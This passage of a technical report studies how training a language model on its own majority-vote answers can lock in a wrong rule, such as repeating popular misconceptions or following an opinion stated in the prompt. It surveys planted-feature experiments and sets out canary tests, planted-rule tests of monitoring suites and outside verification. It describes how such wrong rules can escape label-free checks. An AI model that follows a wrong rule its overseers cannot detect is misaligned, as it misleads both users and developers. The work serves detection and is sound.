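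So hidden states can contain information that votes don't. But these models had learned to output something other than what they represented, whereas a model trained on a self-generated reward may never have represented the truth on the questions it gets wrong. Anomaly detection also needs normal cases for comparison, and if the base model already followed the wrong rule, its errors would look normal.

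### The diagnostics and the four end states

The table applies the report's main measurements to the exam, assuming that 40 of the 100 questions concern common misconceptions and that CONSTANT, LOCKED and SOUND each make errors at the same rate on these questions as on the other 60.

| Measurement | CONSTANT | LOCKED | WRONG-RULE | SOUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward and vote share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
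| Semantic entropy and final flip rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC of the vote share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled answer entropy | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective rank of answer vectors, uncentred | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Majority answers changed since the base model | 75 | 0 | 48 to 64 | 35 to 45 |
| Accuracy, and pass@k at every $k$ | 25% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
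| Questions lost since the base model | 75 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Right on the 40 misconception questions | 10 | 24 | 0 | 38 |
| Right on the 60 ordinary questions | 15 | 36 | 60 | 57 |

The end states don't determine response length, repetition, token entropy or the variety of methods, because they specify only the final answers.

Pooled entropy and effective rank identify CONSTANT, and labelled accuracy identifies SOUND. No total computed on the finished model distinguishes LOCKED from WRONG-RULE.

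The number of changed majority answers separates them here only because the exam's base model didn't already follow the wrong rule. A real base model is trained on a lot of text that repeats common misconceptions. If the popular answer was already its most common one, sharpening alone would produce WRONG-RULE without changing any majority answers. The last two rows would still reveal the rule, because they score the two kinds of question separately.

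### Canaries for a particular wrong rule

Suppose the developer writes 50 new canaries, 20 on misconceptions and 30 on ordinary matters. LOCKED should get about 12 of the misconception canaries and 18 of the ordinary ones right, while WRONG-RULE should get 0 and 30. Both total 30, so the developer can't tell them apart by the total alone. Scoring the two groups separately distinguishes them with very few canaries, because LOCKED would get five misconception canaries in a row wrong only 1% of the time.

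A real model will probably follow a rule only some of the time, which makes the rule harder to detect. With scores of 8 out of 20 and 22 out of 30, the gap is 33 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. With 10 out of 20 and 20 out of 30, the gap is 17 points, or only 1.2 standard errors. The developer would need roughly 130 canaries of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

A gap in accuracy can also arise because misconception questions are harder, so the developer should score the base model on the same canaries. Recording which wrong answer the model gives also helps. If LOCKED's eight errors on the misconception canaries were spread evenly over three wrong options, about three would match the popular answer, whereas WRONG-RULE would give the popular answer all 20 times.

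To design such canaries, the developer first has to guess the rule. Useful candidates include:

- what most people believe, or what the labellers would answer
- an opinion stated in the prompt
- the political leaning or tone of a statement
- surface features, such as the length or position of an option

The list of lost canaries is another source of ideas, as are questions whose majority answers changed at about the same time.

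The developer then selects questions on which the rule and the truth disagree, because random canaries may include very few of them. If a rule agrees with the truth on 95% of questions, a model that follows it will score 95%, the same as SOUND, and only about ten of 200 random canaries will distinguish the two.

A pattern found by reading errors needs testing on fresh questions. If a developer tries 30 independent candidate rules, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, on random errors, the chance that at least one will appear to fit is 79%. The fresh questions should differ in topic and wording, so that the test measures the rule rather than a few memorised answers.

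This search will miss some rules, as happened in Ding's balanced runs, so overall accuracy is still worth measuring after the developer has ruled out every candidate on the list.

### Planted features

Researchers first demonstrated this problem by adding a distracting feature on purpose and checking whether a label-free method would find it instead of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested methods that train a probe on a frozen model. One of these, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and feeds the model two versions of it, $x^+$ ending in "yes" and $x^-$ ending in "no". If $p$ is the probe's estimate that a version is true, the loss for that question is

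$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 when the probe is certain.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring this loss to 0. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. Setting $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms 0. They also prove that, for a symmetric version of the loss, reversing any probe's verdicts on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. This second result is the relabelling argument for questions with two answers.

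The proofs don't show that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it. Both depend on which features are prominent in the hidden states, so the experiments used planted features that were prominent.

In one test, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the label-free probes fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them sorted the prompts by the added word. In another test, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

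A third test is the closest to WRONG-RULE. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search made the same errors on texts about companies, while doing well on the other 13 categories. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Half of the texts in this test were about companies, which made the failure easy to see. If all 14 categories had been equally common, a probe that failed only on companies would have been wrong on 7% of the texts.

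The other label-free methods in that test kept their accuracy on companies, so the effect depends on the method as well as the data. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe could have produced the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

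*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* later tested more methods with less artificial features. Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school-level mathematics problem, and one solution, chosen at random, had an added feature. When the prompt said a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

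A feature's prominence therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a method that ignores odd punctuation may still follow a stated opinion. These tests used only prompts and probes on frozen models, so they show which rules are easy to find in a base model, but not which ones training on a self-generated reward would strengthen.

### Training on a model's own labels

Other researchers have trained models on labels that the models produced themselves. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together and then fine-tunes the model on them. ICM scores a labelled set $D$ by

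$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled examples})-I(D),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first part is high when the base model can predict each label from the others.

This score depends on the meaning of the examples, so the relabelling argument doesn't apply to it. But "what most people believe" is also a coherent way to label statements, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the labels are true. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, ICM did seem to favor truth over popular belief. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9% accuracy with ICM and 92.0% with true labels.

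Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that information about the true labels had leaked into this result. The consistency rule required answers to the same TruthfulQA question to get the same predicted label if they had the same true label. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The method had to mark all four true or all four false, and false was the obvious choice because the answers contradict each other. The leak probably explains only part of the accuracy, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

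Wen and colleagues also report limits of ICM. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the base model linked a poem's quality to the sun. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, removing the consistency rule almost always led ICM to give every example the same label.

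When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. They declined to report the earlier peak, because a developer without labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

They also tested simpler methods in which the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512. With about 2,000 training examples, the best of these methods did almost as well as training on true labels. With about 30,000, most improved no further, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes. Setting all the labels before training began avoided the collapse.

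A score between 50% and 55% is close to chance on a balanced set with two labels. The models could have been giving every example the same label or following a balanced rule unrelated to the task. Shrivastava and colleagues don't say which, though counting how often the models gave each label would have distinguished the two. They warn that their methods may fail where a common human belief is both consistent and wrong, which is the WRONG-RULE case.

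### Planting a rule to test the monitoring

Nobody seems to have planted a wrong rule in a model and then trained that model on a self-generated reward. A developer can still use a planted rule to test a monitoring suite before relying on it.

The simplest way to test whether the suite can detect an informative wrong solution is to fine-tune a copy of the base model to give popular wrong answers on misconception questions and right answers on the rest. Someone who doesn't know this rule then runs the whole suite on the copy. They should also run it on copies fine-tuned the same amount on correct answers, because otherwise a suite that flags every model would pass.

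A useful test varies both the kind of rule and its strength. One copy might follow the popular answer on every misconception question and another on only a fifth of them. Some rules should also be less prominent than a stated opinion. If the suite detects all ten planted rules, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would detect at least 74% of rules like these.

Planted rules may also be easier to find than natural ones, since the developer chose them and fine-tuning tends to apply them evenly. Missing a planted rule is therefore more informative than finding one. After a miss, the developer can add canaries for that rule, but needs to plant a different one to check whether the suite has improved in general.

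For a test closer to the real run, the developer can train a small model on the self-generated reward, using training questions that include a randomly chosen answer attributed to some character. Canaries on which the character is wrong would show whether the model learned to follow the stated answer.

### How often the majority is wrong

Majority answers are wrong more often on harder questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the base model's majority answer was wrong on about 25% of MATH-500 and 49% of the harder competition problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. The table gives single-sample accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on each difficulty level of MATH-500.

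| Level | Base model | After majority-vote training | After training with tool-verified votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

If majority-vote training had locked every question, the share of wrong majorities would run from 5% at level 1 to 53% at level 5.

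The base model did worse at level 1 than at level 3, so difficulty can't be the main reason for its low scores. It may often have given its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. If so, a large part of the gain came from fixing the format.

### What outside verification changes

In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response counts as five votes instead of one in their best setting. Suppose five samples end in 260 and two end in the right answer, 270. If the check approves one of the 270 samples, 270 wins by 6 to 5. But if it also wrongly approves one of the 260 samples, 260 wins by 9 to 6.

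Such mistakes were common. The 1.5-billion-parameter checker used for the Qwen mathematics model approved only about half of the right responses, and only 39% of the responses it approved were right. Its overall accuracy was 73%. These figures imply that about 21% of all responses were right, so rejecting every response would have been more accurate (79%). The check was still useful because approved responses were nearly three times as likely to be right as rejected ones (39% against 14%). These error rates also explain why giving approved responses extra votes worked better than discarding the rest.

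Verification raised that model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%, a gain of about one and a half of the 30 problems. It changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. These shares fall as the questions get harder, even though wrong majorities become more common. This may be partly because verification can only promote a right answer if at least one sample contains it. The share of changed winners is therefore a poor estimate of how many majorities are wrong.

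On MATH-500, verification added only 1.6 points of accuracy despite changing many more winners, and results varied by three to four points between runs. Many of the changes must have made no lasting difference, and some may have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

The clearest result comes from logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy on new puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with votes checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. The solver checks each proposed solution against the puzzle's rules, so it can reject a wrong solution even when the model gives it consistently.

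An outside program isn't enough if its result depends on the answer it is supposed to check. A 0.5-billion-parameter checker gave lower accuracy than ordinary majority voting. It often copied the response's final answer into a line of code that printed it, so a wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one. Giving the trained model tools while still rewarding the majority answer also made results worse. Liao and colleagues attribute this to tool-use errors that the vote amplified.

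In *JURY-RL*, a failed formal proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, because the fault may lie in the translation into formal language or in the search for a proof. A successful proof shows only that the answer is correct for the formal version of the question, which may differ from the original, so a developer should read a sample of the translations.

Outside checks also cover only questions that a program can test. Most common misconceptions can't be tested this way, so the developer still depends on labelled canaries for those.

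### The order of the checks

Checks that need no labels come first because the developer can run them at every step. The planted-rule test is best done before the run, when the developer can still fix the monitoring.

| Check | What a bad result justifies | What a good result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooled majority answers and text quality | Stopping the run, if the answers no longer depend on the question or the text has broken down | Ruling out the constant solution, but no claim about accuracy |
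| 2. Majority answers compared with the base model's | Running the canaries at once, if many questions move to the same answer | If almost nothing changed, concluding that training has mostly sharpened existing favourites, including the wrong ones |
| 3. Accuracy on canaries inside and outside the pool | Returning to an earlier checkpoint, once reserve canaries confirm the fall | Ruling out a fall larger than the margin of error, on questions like the canaries |
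| 4. Pass@k and the list of lost canaries | Concluding that training removed particular correct answers, once fresh samples confirm it | Ruling out widespread loss at the tested values of $k$ |
| 5. Canaries on which a suspected rule and the truth disagree | Concluding that the model follows the rule, once fresh questions confirm it | Ruling out that rule at the strength the test could detect |
| 6. Outside checks on a random sample of the unlabelled pool | Estimating how many majority answers are wrong | Setting an upper limit on wrong majorities, if the checker is reliable |

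Calibration and effective rank come after these checks. Users can judge from calibration how far to trust the model's confidence, and a sudden change in effective rank is a reason to repeat the canary tests.

Passing one check doesn't make the next unnecessary, because a run can pass the first four and still follow a wrong rule on a small share of questions. In Yang's comparisons, 2% to 3% of questions locked, and most canary sets can't detect damage on that scale. For the sixth check, if a reliable checker finds no wrong majority among 100 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the majorities in the checkable part of the pool are wrong. This bound doesn't apply to questions the checker can't handle.
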